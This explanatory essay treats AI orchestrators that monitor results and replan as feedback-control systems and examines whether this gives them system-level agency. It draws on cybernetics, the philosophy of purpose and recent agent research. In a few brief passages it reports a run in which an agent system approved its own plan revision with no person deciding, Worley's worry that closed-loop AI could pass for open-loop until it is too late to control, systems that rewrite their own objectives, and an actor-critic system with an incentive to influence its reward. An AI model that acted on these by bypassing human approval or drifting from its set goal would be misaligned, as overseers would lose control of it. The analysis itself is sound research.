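# AI Systems That Monitor Results and Replan Automatically: Feedback Control and System-Level Agency

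## Feedback loops and AI systems that revise their own plans

In a feedback loop, a system measures the results of its actions and uses the measurements to decide what to do next. Thermostats, autopilots and cruise controls work this way. In the past few years, software developers have begun to build feedback loops out of AI models. In such a system, one program divides a job into steps, hands each step to another AI component, checks the results, and writes a new plan if they fall short. Often no person is involved between the first plan and the finished job.

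Most of the components are AI services. A service performs a bounded task on request, such as classifying an email or drafting a reply, and then stops. The engineer K. Eric Drexler made the term central to one strand of thinking about advanced AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he objected that studies of very capable AI had typically pictured the mind of a single rational agent, although the AI systems that developers produce are quite unlike minds. In a 2018 talk at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, he described services as doing roughly what someone wants "in bounded time with bounded resources." The definition on the online forum LessWrong adds bounded results and contrasts a service with an agent that carries out open-ended goals over an unbounded period.

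Usage has loosened since then. *Agentic Services Computing* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies the word to persistent, goal-oriented agents that start actions on their own and remember earlier sessions, which is close to what the older definition rules out. The older sense is more useful for thinking about systems that replan, because it raises the question of how the whole system can keep going when every component stops after finishing its task.

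### Open and closed loops

A boiler on a timer burns for two hours every morning whether the house is freezing or stuffy. Engineers call this an open loop because the device that acts gets no information about the result. A thermostat closes the loop. *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the first chapter of a control engineering textbook, begins with an example in which the outside air is 50°F and the thermostat setting rises from 55°F to 65°F at six in the morning. The furnace runs until the room is slightly warmer than 65°F, then shuts off until the room is slightly cooler, and the cycle repeats until the setting changes.

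The setting of 65°F is the reference, the value the controller is designed to maintain. Room temperature is the controlled variable, and the error is the difference between the measured temperature and the reference. Heat leaking through the walls is a disturbance, an outside influence that the loop counteracts. The thermostat needs no information about the weather or an open door, because anything that cools the room changes the error and the furnace replaces the lost heat. But the loop controls only the temperature at the sensor. One of the textbook's authors put new ovens against the wall behind his thermostat, and on cold days his study now gets very cold when the ovens are on.

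Gain is how strongly a controller acts on a given error. A household furnace is either on or off, but many controllers act in proportion to the error. If r is the reference, y the measurement and K the gain, the action u is:

u = K(r − y)

The textbook's cruise control example shows how gain reduces the effect of a disturbance. Each degree of throttle adds 10 mph, and a 1% uphill grade reduces speed by 5 mph. If an open-loop controller fixes the throttle for 65 mph, the car slows to 60 on the hill. With a closed-loop controller that has a gain of 10, the car slows by only about 0.05 mph on the same hill. On level ground, however, it travels at 64.4 mph rather than the set 65, because a proportional controller opens the throttle only while some error remains.

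A higher gain would shrink that error further, but too much gain can make the loop unstable, as when a microphone near a loudspeaker picks up its own amplified sound and the system squeals. Delay, the time between a change in the world and the loop's response to it, makes this worse. A radiator takes minutes to warm the air around the sensor, so the furnace keeps burning after it has supplied enough heat. A controller with a high gain and a long delay reacts strongly to conditions that have already passed.

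### The parts of an AI orchestrator

An orchestrator is the program or model that divides a job among services, orders their work and uses their results. Its planner turns the job into steps, and executors, usually services, carry them out. A monitor compares the results with those expected under the plan, and a replanner writes a new plan if they fall short. A single model can fill several of these roles under different instructions. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) likens the orchestrator to the MAPE-K loop (monitor, analyze, plan and execute, over shared knowledge) from autonomic computing, an older effort to build computer systems that manage themselves.

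Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, apply the proportional rule to agents that run on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. They treat the text accumulated so far as the state of the system, the model as the regulator, and the results of its actions as the feedback signal. They point out that a thermostat responds mechanically to the number it receives, whereas an LLM that receives a compiler error or a page of search results sometimes produces its old plan again as though nothing had come back. This fault, which they call feedback blindness, leaves the loop open in practice even though the system was designed with a closed one.

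### A support backlog held at 200 tickets

Suppose a company wants its customer support backlog to stay at 200 open tickets. One service counts the open tickets, another plans the next cycle's work, and several more answer and close tickets. A final service compares the new count with 200 and revises the plan. The company's staff chose the target and then left the pipeline running.

The pipeline follows a proportional rule. Each cycle, it closes enough tickets to offset the expected new arrivals, plus a fraction k of the excess over 200. If the excess is e in one cycle, then in the next it is:

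e(next) = (1 − k) × e

The gain, k, is the fraction of the excess removed at each step. With k = 0.5, an excess of 80 tickets falls to 40, then 20, then 10. With k = 0.25, it falls more slowly, to 60, then 45, then about 34.

A faulty product update then creates a disturbance by adding 10 unforecast tickets per cycle. An open-loop pipeline, which closes the forecast number of tickets and never recounts the backlog, falls another 10 tickets behind every cycle. The closed loop with k = 0.5 settles when each cycle's correction equals the 10 extra arrivals. Because the correction is half the excess, the excess settles at 20 tickets and the backlog at 220. This is the same kind of leftover error that keeps the textbook's car at 64.4 mph. The closed loop limits the backlog without any information about the faulty update.

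| Control term | House | AI orchestrator in general | Support pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 65°F | The task or target that a user sets | 200 open tickets |
| Controlled variable | Temperature at the sensor | Whatever the monitor checks | The count of open tickets |
| Error | 10 degrees too cold | Gap between results and expectations | 80 tickets too many |
| Disturbance | Cold wind, an open door | A broken tool, changed data | Tickets nobody forecast |
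| Gain | Heat per degree of error | Size of the change to the plan for a given shortfall | The fraction k |
| Delay | Minutes for heat to reach the sensor | Waiting for services, then replanning | Time from a customer's message to a plan that allows for it |

The "orchestrator in general" column is looser than the others. Few orchestrators have a numerical gain, but researchers have imposed one. *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026) describes LLM agents that estimate numerical quantities while software outside the models suggests a correction to each agent. The correction is a fixed fraction (the gain) of the agent's error at an earlier step. If there is no lag and the agents follow the suggestion exactly, this is the backlog rule.

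### Repeating a step, replanning and changing the goal

An orchestrator can respond to a failure by retrying a step, replanning, or changing the goal. These responses can look alike in a log file but have quite different implications. Say a service fails to answer a billing ticket because the customer database timed out. The orchestrator can call the service again, which repeats the step without changing the plan. If the database is down for the day, retrying will not help, and the replanner may move all the services onto tickets that need no database lookup. This is replanning, because the plan changes but the goal is still 200 open tickets. Changing the goal would mean accepting 300 open tickets or having the pipeline pursue faster replies instead.

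The literature does not distinguish these terms consistently. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, use "goal re-planning" to mean the ability to revise the objective itself. They place it at the top of a five-level scale, two levels above the ability to switch between existing strategies. Wang and colleagues similarly separate a fast inner loop, which replans toward the current goal when the agent strays, from a slow outer loop, which revises the goal or refers the matter to a person after persistent failure. They warn that merging the two loops will make a design either rigid or prone to drift.

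A system that replans keeps its goal and looks for another way to reach it, so it can continue when a permanent obstacle would defeat repeated attempts at the same plan. The voice assistant in *AnovaX* (2026) is a small example. If its initial plan fails at an essential step, a recovery routine receives the user's original goal and the record of the failure, then looks for an alternative without consulting the user again. Its designers limited the routine to six turns and twenty helper agents.

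Designers can also let a system stop. *When Tools Fail* (2026), a benchmark of recovery from tool failures, includes failure-aware instructions that tell the model to stop and report the failed step if no available tool or approach can complete it.

### An orchestrator at work

Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee (2026), who work at the business software company SAP, describe one of these systems in unusual detail in *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale*. Their orchestrator handles a continuous stream of business events by coordinating up to 200 specialist services. In one test scenario, a factory planning a two-week production run needs a full picture of its equipment's reliability.

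The request goes to a task manager, where an LLM decides whether it starts a new task or belongs to an existing one, gives it a priority, and queues it. The planner reads short summaries of all the registered services and loads full descriptions of only the relevant ones. It then builds a graph of steps, with arrows from each step to the steps that need its output. Software checks the graph for errors, such as circular dependencies, before anything runs. The executor sends out every step whose inputs are ready, in parallel when possible.

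After each reply, a small, fast model returns one of three verdicts: CONTINUE if the reply is satisfactory, RETRY with an amended message if it is incomplete, or INTERRUPT if the failure requires a different plan. In the factory scenario, the equipment service reports the machines' current condition but omits the failure forecast, so the right verdict is RETRY with a more specific question. The orchestrator also counts its calls to services. When the count reaches a preset limit, work pauses at a checkpoint even if nothing has gone wrong, and the task manager checks for more urgent tasks and for new events relevant to the current one.

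The replanner runs after an INTERRUPT, at a checkpoint, or when a task resumes after a suspension. An LLM decides whether the plan needs to change and, if so, whether it needs different services. If the plan needs to change but can use the current services, the replanner keeps the finished steps and edits the remaining ones. If it needs different services, the replanner searches the registry again and makes a new plan, with the earlier results as context.

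None of this changes the task, but an outside event can. In one scenario, auditors demand a different method of recognizing revenue 25 seconds into a run of a company's monthly accounts, and the orchestrator has to reverse entries it has already posted. Its response can also be delayed, because it cannot switch to something urgent while waiting for a service to reply. Dhanyamraju and colleagues list this as an open problem.

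A replanner did not guarantee recovery. In the failure scenarios, this design's final answers contained about 94% of the expected information with fewer than 10 services to choose from, 68% with 20 to 80, and 32% with 200. A simpler design, in which one model alternates between reasoning and acting without an advance plan, scored 59% with 200 services. The comparison is weak because the margins of error at that scale are close to 30 percentage points on either side, the scenarios differed from scale to scale, and LLMs played the part of the services. Still, Dhanyamraju and colleagues suggest a plausible explanation: each time the system replanned, it searched the same confusing registry and could compound its earlier mistakes.

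*Clarus* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the orchestrator pause whenever a step needs human approval, but it also reports a run in which the system revised its plan without anyone making the decision. Eight AI agents were producing a research paper about a new benchmark. An auditing component gave one experimental step a score of zero because the origin of some of its software was in doubt and the supporting evidence was thin. Instead of assembling the paper, the system raised a checkpoint and recommended a repair. A person could have made the decision at that point, but someone had switched on automatic decisions before the project started, so the system accepted its own recommendation and replaced version 1 of the experiment plan with version 2, under the same research goal. This single demonstration shows that such a loop can run unattended, but it gives little evidence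 of how good the repair was.

Neither system is unusual. *Magentic-One* (2024) already had an outer loop that held the plan and an inner loop that checked progress, with a counter that forced a new plan after too many stalled rounds. *GeoFaham* (2026), which analyzes maps and imagery for disaster response, uses the same two loops. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) sorted 1,547 recent papers on AI agents that carry out long tasks and placed 245 under recovery through self-correction and replanning.

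### Does closing the loop produce a system that pursues a goal?

The SAP orchestrator's tasks end, as did the research paper, but the support pipeline has no final step. Its services can fail, its plans can change every hour, and an engineer can replace any component, yet the count keeps returning toward 200. This is persistent goal pursuit, which means continued action toward one reference across many plans, failures and replaced parts. It is disputed whether this amounts to system-level agency, meaning goal pursuit that belongs to the whole system, whether or not any component has it. Agency in this sense need not involve a mind. Alenezi (2026), in *From Prompt–Response to Goal-Directed Systems*, treats it as "an architectural capability, not anthropomorphic intent."

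There are four main views:

- **Feedback is enough.** In the tradition of cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century science of control and communication, a system that corrects itself toward a reference is already purposeful, and a thermostat is a modest case.
- **Goal-directedness comes in degrees.** A system has more or less of it depending on how much it can alter while it runs, which is what Eslami and Yu's five levels rank.
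- **A replanning system can remain a service.** On the view that builds on Drexler, a loop with bounded tasks and a clear structure is still a service, however often it replans.
- **The model supplies the goal pursuit.** On this view the wiring matters less than the AI model inside it and what that model learned in training.

Recent engineering work both supports and challenges the last view. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, find that developers increasingly train the models themselves to plan and recover from errors. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues instead that the model alone is open-loop, and that error recovery and long-run coherence come from the harness, the software that surrounds the model and feeds results back to it.

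People with any of these views could accept the same description of the support pipeline on an ordinary day, but they would disagree about what it would do when a manager reopens 100 tickets that the services had closed too hastily and the count jumps to 300.

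## The view that feedback alone makes a system purposeful

When the manager reopens the 100 tickets, the pipeline counts 300, finds an excess of 100 and starts closing tickets again. An observer can predict this by knowing that the pipeline compares the count with 200 and acts to reduce the difference. The observer does not need to know which AI models answer the tickets, or whether any of them has a goal. On the feedback view, this comparison and correction are also enough to give the pipeline a purpose.

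### A classification of behavior from 1943

The view goes back to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), a seven-page paper by the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow. It grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor. As Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the device was meant to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The paper classifies the behavior of machines and living things by the same tests. It defines behavior as any change in an object relative to its surroundings, and it examines only inputs and outputs, leaving the object's internal structure to other methods.

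Their classification amounts to four questions, each of which applies only if the answer to the one above it is yes:

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object supply the energy for what it does? | Active: a self-propelled torpedo | Passive: a thrown stone |
| Can an observer interpret the behavior as directed to a goal? | Purposeful: a torpedo that seeks its target | Purposeless: a roulette wheel, a clock |
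| Do signals from the goal guide the object on its way? | Feedback, or "teleological": an amoeba following a source | No feedback: a snake's strike, too fast to correct |
| Does the object anticipate where the goal will be? | Predictive: a cat running to where the mouse is heading | Non-predictive: the amoeba |

In this scheme, a goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation in time or space with another object or event, as when a torpedo hits a ship. A clock counts as purposeless, even though its maker had a purpose, because its hands move in an orderly way but toward no final condition. Teleology traditionally means explanation by goals. Rosenblueth and colleagues restricted the term to behavior controlled by negative feedback, in which an error produces a correction that opposes it. In positive feedback, the returning signal adds to the input instead of correcting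 an error, as when an amplifier feeds part of its output back in.

Their idea of purpose began with voluntary action. A person who decides to drink from a glass selects the purpose, and the muscles follow without separate commands. But they left awareness out of the definition, partly because they wanted one analysis to cover machines and organisms. They also wanted to make teleology respectable again. Scientists had rejected it chiefly because it seemed to require a future event to cause a present one. A feedback loop doesn't require this. The furnace starts at six o'clock because the room is ten degrees too cold then, and the later warmth plays no part in starting it.

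The approach also led Rosenblueth and colleagues to propose that the main function of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. A machine that chases a moving light can overshoot, correct too strongly and swing more widely each time until it misses. Patients with damage to the cerebellum do something similar when they lift a glass of water, and the hand swings more and more as it nears the mouth.

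Before its loop is closed, the support pipeline resembles another of their examples, a machine aimed at a lamp although it cannot detect light. It closes the forecast number of tickets no matter how far behind it falls. Once the recount feeds into the next plan, the error controls the work and the pipeline counts as teleological. It is also closer to the cat than to the amoeba because it forecasts new arrivals.

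The best argument for the feedback view is that those two cases differ so little. The models are the same, and the services that answer tickets have the same instructions. The difference is one new connection, which lets the system detect that the plan is failing and respond, as the company's staff used to do.

### Closing a loop with open-loop parts

Gordon Worley applies this distinction to AI risk in the essay *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*. His example is a paperclip machine that produces fewer clips than it could. If the machine is open-loop, someone has to improve it and can first ask whether more paperclips are a good idea. A closed-loop machine can improve itself without anyone asking. He compares the closed-loop machine to a nuclear "dead hand", which launches automatically, and the open-loop machine to a system in which a person makes the final decision.

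Worley also points out that combining two or more open-loop systems can easily produce a closed one. The support pipeline shows how. Let x be the number of open tickets, a the expected arrivals and c the number of tickets to close. The planning service receives one count and returns one number:

c = a + k(x − 200)

The answering services receive c, close that many tickets and stop. Neither the planner nor the answering services check what happened afterward, so each is open-loop. Now suppose a simple timer recounts the backlog every cycle and sends the new count to the planner. If arrivals match the forecast, the next count is:

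x(next) = x + a − c = x − k(x − 200)

Subtracting 200 from both sides gives the backlog rule, e(next) = (1 − k) × e. No service produces this behavior by itself, because the loop runs through the ticket database, where the answering services' work changes the planner's next input.

By the 1943 definition, a closed loop counts as purposeful only if its feedback is negative. A planner might schedule fewer replies when the queue is long, because sorting a long queue uses up its time. With k = −0.5 instead of 0.5, an excess of 80 grows to 120 and then 180. This loop is closed, but its feedback is positive, so it does not count as purposeful. A loop can also form without a designer. If two retailers' pricing programs each read the other's website, they form a loop that neither retailer intended.

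Worley would still restrict closed-loop AI. He proposes a moratorium on autonomous systems with no human in the loop, and especially on AI that improves itself or trains other AI. He guesses that this might make people 20% safer, a figure he offers without a calculation. Besides the problem of combined parts, he lists four others:

- No physical system is completely isolated from its own effects, so none is truly open-loop.
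- A system can be open at one level and closed at another. An LLM's weights may stay fixed while its memory or the text in front of it changes its behavior.
- A closed-loop system could pass for an open-loop one until it was too late to control.
- People will go on improving open-loop systems, which can become dangerous as part of a larger loop with a person inside it.

For AI orchestrators, the problem of combined parts seems the most serious. An inspector who examined the planner and the answering services separately would find only programs that finish their task and stop. A workable rule would have to cover how the programs are connected, meaning which one reads the results and whether it can order new work without a person's approval.

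Commenters on the essay raised objections from control engineering. One argued that Worley's definition is too loose, because a loop is closed only if it evaluates its output against some objective and feeds that evaluation back as input. By the commenter's standard, a chatbot that reads its own earlier words is merely autoregressive, meaning it generates text from previous text, while the pipeline is a closed loop because it compares the count with 200.

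Another objection was that closed-loop AI is already common. Process manufacturers have used it since the mid-1990s in model predictive control, which often includes neural networks, and self-driving cars, unmanned aircraft and advanced heating systems also depend on it. Engineers make these systems safer by limiting how far, how fast and in which direction the AI can adjust each setting. The commenter suggested that anyone writing rules about humans in the loop should start there.

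This is a good argument against restricting closed loops in general, but it is weaker against the core of Worley's proposal, which concerns AI that improves itself or trains other AI. An engineer can list a factory controller's valves in advance and set a limit for each, but a replanner that runs on an LLM may choose a method that nobody listed. A third commenter called the proposal a non-starter because its safety comes from crippling the systems. Worley replied that most AI safety policies work that way and that he had not offered the proposal as a route to safe AI.

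### Does the definition admit too much?

Worley's argument requires only that some systems respond to their results and others do not. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow went further and called the responsive systems purposeful, and philosophers attacked that claim. The first prominent critic was Richard Taylor, who noted in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) that under their definition even a static object shows behavior if other things move around it.

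His objections to their account of purpose were more damaging. Nahas (2025) recounts two of them in *Organisms as Agents*, a doctoral thesis on purpose in biology. On their account, a clock that breaks down at midnight on January 1 seems to have been purposeful, because it has reached a final condition that correlates in time with another event. A roulette wheel, the standard example of purposelessness, also becomes purposeful if someone adds a weight to it.

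The stopped clock fails the feedback test, even if it passes the looser test for purpose, because its hands stay at one o'clock if someone pushes them there. The weighted wheel is a harder case to answer because it tends to return to the same position after a push.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complaining of "little, if anything, in our paper to which he does not emphatically object." According to Nahas, they accepted that the weighted wheel's behavior was purposeful. They revised the classification to include passive purposeful behavior, such as that of the wheel and the compass needle. They also insisted that observers must be able to recognize purpose from the act itself, without speculating about the structure of whatever performs it.

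The reply makes the theory consistent, but if a compass needle has a purpose, then calling the support pipeline purposeful tells us very little about it. The reasoning also has a gap, because people may recognize purpose by watching behavior even if purpose consists of something more than behavior. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, distinguishes what makes a process goal-directed from how people can tell that it is. He uses the distinction against a later philosopher, Ernest Nagel, but it applies here too.

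Nagel tried to keep the feedback approach while excluding the trivial cases. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau tests Nagel's attempts against a marble in a bowl. The marble has both supposed marks of a goal-directed system, since it reaches the bottom from any starting point and returns there after a push. Nagel added that independent variables must govern the system. Bedau's counterexample is a pendulum on a rubber band, whose length changes with the temperature. To meet the stricter condition that the restoring forces themselves be independent, he puts a magnet under a steel pendulum.

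Nagel makes a more promising suggestion about the Watt governor, a device with spinning arms that regulates a steam engine's speed. If the governor is disconnected from the engine, the spread of its arms no longer depends on the engine's speed. The regulation therefore comes from how someone connected the parts, not from the laws of nature alone. Bedau objects that the marble also stops returning to the bottom of the bowl if the bowl is shattered.

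But the two cases differ in a way that matters for AI systems. An engineer can disconnect the governor and leave the engine running in an open loop. A company can likewise stop the recount while its services go on closing tickets. Nobody can do this to the marble, because gravity acts on it directly and there is no measurement to disconnect. Requiring the loop to contain a separate measurement would exclude the marble, the pendulums, the compass needle and the weighted wheel, but keep the thermostat and the pipeline. It would also mean looking inside the system, which Rosenblueth and Wiener wanted to avoid.

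### Goals that do not exist

A second group of objections concerns what the goal is. The 1943 definition requires signals from the goal, but some goals cannot send any. The philosopher Israel Scheffler pursued this problem in *Thoughts on teleology* (1958). It was already familiar from an example by Ralph Barton Perry, who had taught Wiener at Harvard: a person can hunt for a pin in a room that contains none. Taylor used the example of knights seeking the Holy Grail, who receive no signals from it if it does not exist. He added that even a torpedo's goal is the destruction of the ship, which has not happened yet, not the ship its sensors detect.

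AI orchestrators can easily end up in the same position. Suppose a lawyer asks one for a ruling that no court ever issued. The orchestrator searches, finds nothing suitable, replans and searches elsewhere. The monitor compares each result with the description in the lawyer's request, and that description guides the search, since a ruling that doesn't exist cannot.

Goals that a system never reaches cause a related difficulty. After the faulty product update, the pipeline with k = 0.5 settles at 220 tickets. Defining its goal as the final condition it reaches would wrongly make that goal 220. An outside observer could find the actual goal by varying the number of unforecast tickets. The backlog settles at 220 with 10 unforecast tickets per cycle, at 210 with 5 and at 200 with none, so the observer can infer that the reference is 200 even while the pipeline is missing it. Perceptual control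 theory, a later school of psychology, relies on experiments of this kind. They would not help with the nonexistent ruling, where the observer would have to read the request to identify the goal.

In both cases, the goal is stored in the system, as a number in the planner's formula or a sentence in a prompt. This weakens the claim that purpose is visible from behavior alone, but it barely weakens the claim about feedback. Wimsatt (1970) observed in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'* that Taylor and Scheffler mainly attacked the black-box method and the word "teleological", and that both sides largely accepted the concept of feedback.

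The philosopher Hans Jonas had a deeper objection, which Nahas endorses. Jonas distinguished serving a purpose from carrying one out. If a mechanism replaces a ship's pilot, the ship may hold the same course, but in his view the purpose still belongs to whoever chose the destination. He held that only living things, which must keep acting to survive, have purposes of their own. By this standard, the target of 200 tickets belongs to the company's staff. That seems right about who has a stake in the target, but it doesn't change the prediction that the pipeline will close tickets when 300 are open.

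Feedback alone therefore does not make a system purposeful, because a loop needs a reference and feedback does not supply one. The biologist Ernst Mayr took a similar position about organisms. Okasha reports Mayr's view that a program inside the organism starts a goal-directed process and encodes its goal, while feedback makes the process more precise. But given a reference and a measurement, negative feedback does explain how a system made entirely of services that stop can keep returning to one target after unpredicted disturbances. It explains this equally well for a thermostat, which can only switch a furnace on and off, and for an orchestrator that can abandon its whole plan and write another.

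## The view that goal-directedness comes in degrees

People who think goal-directedness comes in degrees look at how much a system can change while it pursues its reference. In their view a thermostat has very little goal-directedness and a replanning system has considerably more.

### From a thermostat to a replanner

A household thermostat can only switch the furnace on or off, following a rule that stays the same until a person changes it. Suppose an electrician replaces the furnace with a unit that cools the house when it receives the "on" signal. On a cold morning the thermostat switches the unit on, the house gets colder, and the thermostat keeps the unit running.

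In 1948 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, that could recover from this kind of trouble on its own. It had four connected units, each with a pivoting magnet whose position affected the currents in the other units. While the magnets stayed near the middle of their range, the machine worked as an ordinary set of feedback loops. If a magnet moved outside its limits, a switch stepped to another of 25 random settings, changing the strength and direction of the feedback, and kept stepping until the magnets settled. Ashby could reverse a connection by hand so that the feedback drove the magnets away from the center instead of steadying them. The machine would then switch settings until it found some that kept the magnets steady with the connection reversed.

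The homeostat can therefore change the link between measurement and action, which is fixed in a thermostat. But nothing guides its search through the 390,625 combinations of its four 25-setting switches, and it detects a bad combination only when a magnet leaves its limits again. A homeostat controlling a heating system might let the pipes freeze several times before it found a good setting.

A planning controller avoids this by testing actions in a model before taking them. Given a model of the house, a weather forecast and a list of electricity prices, it can compare thousands of heating schedules and choose the cheapest one that keeps the rooms at 65°F. However, its model and its list of possible actions usually stay as the designers wrote them. If the electrician reverses the heater, every schedule it computes will rest on a false assumption that it cannot correct, so the homeostat would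 cope better despite being a much cruder machine.

An AI replanner can vary its method. After the faulty product update, the fixed-formula support pipeline stayed 20 tickets over its target. An LLM-based replanner could read the new tickets, find that most describe the same fault, send every affected customer a single notice and pass a bug report to the developers. Nobody needs to have listed those steps in advance. The replanner changes which services take part, what they do and in what order, while the target stays at 200.

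### Agency as authority over the controller

Eslami and Yu base their definition of agency on this kind of latitude. They define agency as runtime authority over four elements of the controller: its parameters, its choice of strategy, its workflow and its objective. A system has agency over an element if the system's own operation determines how that element changes. Choices that designers make before deployment, such as which tools to put in the library, do not count.

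Their five levels add these powers one after another, and each level keeps the powers below it. The examples here apply the levels to the support pipeline:

| Level | What the system can change while it runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, because it follows a fixed law | The planner always removes half the excess |
| 2 | Its parameters and memory | It raises k from 0.25 to 0.5 when the backlog falls too slowly |
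| 3 | Which ready-made strategy or tool it uses | It switches from individual replies to bulk replies above 300 tickets |
| 4 | How its components connect | It inserts a service that merges duplicate tickets before anyone answers them |
| 5 | Its objective and the design of the controller | It starts pursuing faster replies instead of 200 tickets |

Eslami and Yu separate agency from autonomy. They call a system autonomous if it acts without outside intervention, even if a fixed law determines everything it does, and they describe such a system as "fully autonomous yet nonagentic." The original support pipeline fits this description. It could hold the backlog near 200 for years with no person involved and still be at level 1. Closing the loop was the step that mattered on the feedback view, but on Eslami and Yu's definition it produces lasting pursuit of a target without any agency.

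The definition also changes the order of the systems on the ladder. A planning controller with a fixed model and a fixed objective belongs at level 1, no matter how clever its schedules are, because it always uses the same procedure to turn information into actions. The homeostat is at level 2 because it changes its own parameters. The SAP orchestrator, which can restructure its workflow during a job, is at about level 4.

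Some researchers set a minimum below which a system does not count as an agent. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, divide systems into those that only react, those that also keep a memory, and those whose rules change through their own activity. They hold that only the last group can have agency, which would rule out the thermostat but not the homeostat. Their examples show how hard it is to sort systems this way, because they list on/off thermostats as purely reactive but "bang bang" thermostats, an engineering term for the same on/off control, as having memory.

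Ferreira (2026) argues in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* that an agent must have five elements: perception, intent, a way of weighing what matters, constraint and feedback. Among systems that have all five, agency is a matter of degree. Ferreira objects that feedback explains how a system steers toward an active target, but not how one of several possible targets becomes active. This problem doesn't arise for the support pipeline, which has only one target, but it does for the SAP task manager whenever a new event arrives.

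Eslami and Yu's scale has two problems as a measure of goal-directedness. It measures authority rather than skill, so a program that rearranged its services at random would rank at level 4 while pursuing no goal. At the top, it also ranks a system higher for changing its goal, although persistence means keeping it. Chiappetta and Mahari's test, described in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), instead grades purpose by how steadily a system holds its goal. A system scores 0 if it only reacts, 1 if it can restate a goal but is easy to redirect, and 2 if it holds the goal within one context or over a short period.

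A system can hold a steady goal with almost no freedom in how it pursues it, as a thermostat does. It can also have plenty of freedom but little steadiness, like a chatbot that takes up whatever the user mentions last. Persistent goal pursuit through replanning requires both, as in a level 4 system that changes everything except its target.

### Testing whether a system would adapt

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) look for goals by experiment. They propose that agents are systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions affected the world differently. This excludes things that produce a result only by accident. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

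Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but ice sends it the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse tries to go right, it finds the cheese with probability:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If the mouse tries to go left, its probability of getting the cheese is 0.30. Now suppose the experimenters put the cheese on the right only 10% of the time and let the mouse learn this over repeated trials. A mouse that is after the cheese will start going left. It will also start going left if the cheese is placed as before but the ice begins to send the mouse the wrong way three times out of four.

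Further experiments can separate ends from means. If the mouse's position no longer affected its chance of getting cheese, the mouse would have no reason to adapt to the ice. Kenton and colleagues infer from this that the mouse's position matters only as a way of getting cheese.

Kenton and colleagues point out that a thermostat fails the test because it would not adapt if the heater began to cool the room. But designers who knew about the change would probably have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process pass together. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) the same way, since the policy is frozen after training and usually fails the test, while the training process that produced it passes. They conclude that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them, which is close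 to Jonas's point that a ship's destination belongs to whoever chose it.

The same test applies to an AI replanner. Suppose the tool that closes a ticket now also sends the customer a survey, and every reply opens two new tickets. The fixed-formula pipeline fails as the thermostat does, because a higher ticket count makes it close more tickets, which raises the count further. An LLM replanner might receive a new description of the tool that explains the change. It passes if it stops using the tool and finds another way to resolve tickets, and fails if it produces its old plan again, a fault that Wang and colleagues call feedback blindness. Two orchestrators with identical diagrams could respond differently, so a diagram of a system can't show whether it would pass.

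The result of the test depends on where the evaluator draws the system's boundary. The LLM's weights are as frozen as those of any trained policy, so a skeptic could object that the replanner has always followed one rule, "read the tool descriptions and act accordingly", and that only its input has changed. This is correct about the model alone. But the whole system also contains the stored tool descriptions, the record of past failures and the current plan, and these do change how it turns a ticket count into action.

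Kenton and colleagues examine the boundary problem in a type of reinforcement learning where a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring and an actor chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. A detailed model contains two agents with different objectives. The actor aims for high ratings from the critic, and the critic aims for accurate predictions. The actor responds to changes in the outside world only through the critic's ratings. A coarser model treats both parts as one agent, which has an incentive to influence the world and the reward. Both models are accurate. A third model counts only the critic as an agent, which implies that the system is not trying to influence the world. Kenton and colleagues reject this model as a mistake.

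This is some of the best support for system-level agency, because it shows that an accurate description of the parts can omit an aim that appears in an accurate description of the whole. However, the example has only one step, and the method assumes that every agent responds optimally to every change, which LLM services do not do.

### Scoring how well a goal predicts behavior

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, point out that Kenton and colleagues' method gives only a yes or a no. They propose a score instead. It measures how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. For a single decision with n options, the score is:

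score = max over m of the average of [log₂ m(choice | situation) − log₂(1/n)]

Here m is a model of a system that pursues the goal with a certain level of skill and is otherwise as random as possible. The formula uses whichever model best predicts the system's actual choices, across every level of skill from always wrong to always right. The second term subtracts the success of pure guessing. The logarithms here are base 2, which gives the result in bits, while MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms. The score for a series of decisions is the sum of the scores for each decision.

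Take a choice between two options. If the system chooses correctly every time, the best model gives the correct option a probability of 1, and the score is:

log₂ 1 − log₂ 0.5 = 0 + 1 = 1 bit

If the system is right 90% of the time, the best model is one that is also right 90% of the time:

0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 + 1 ≈ −0.14 − 0.33 + 1 = 0.53 bits

MacDermott and colleagues work through the case of 80% accuracy, which gives a score of about 0.28 bits, while 50% accuracy gives zero. The score falls quickly because even a few mistakes make chance a more plausible explanation.

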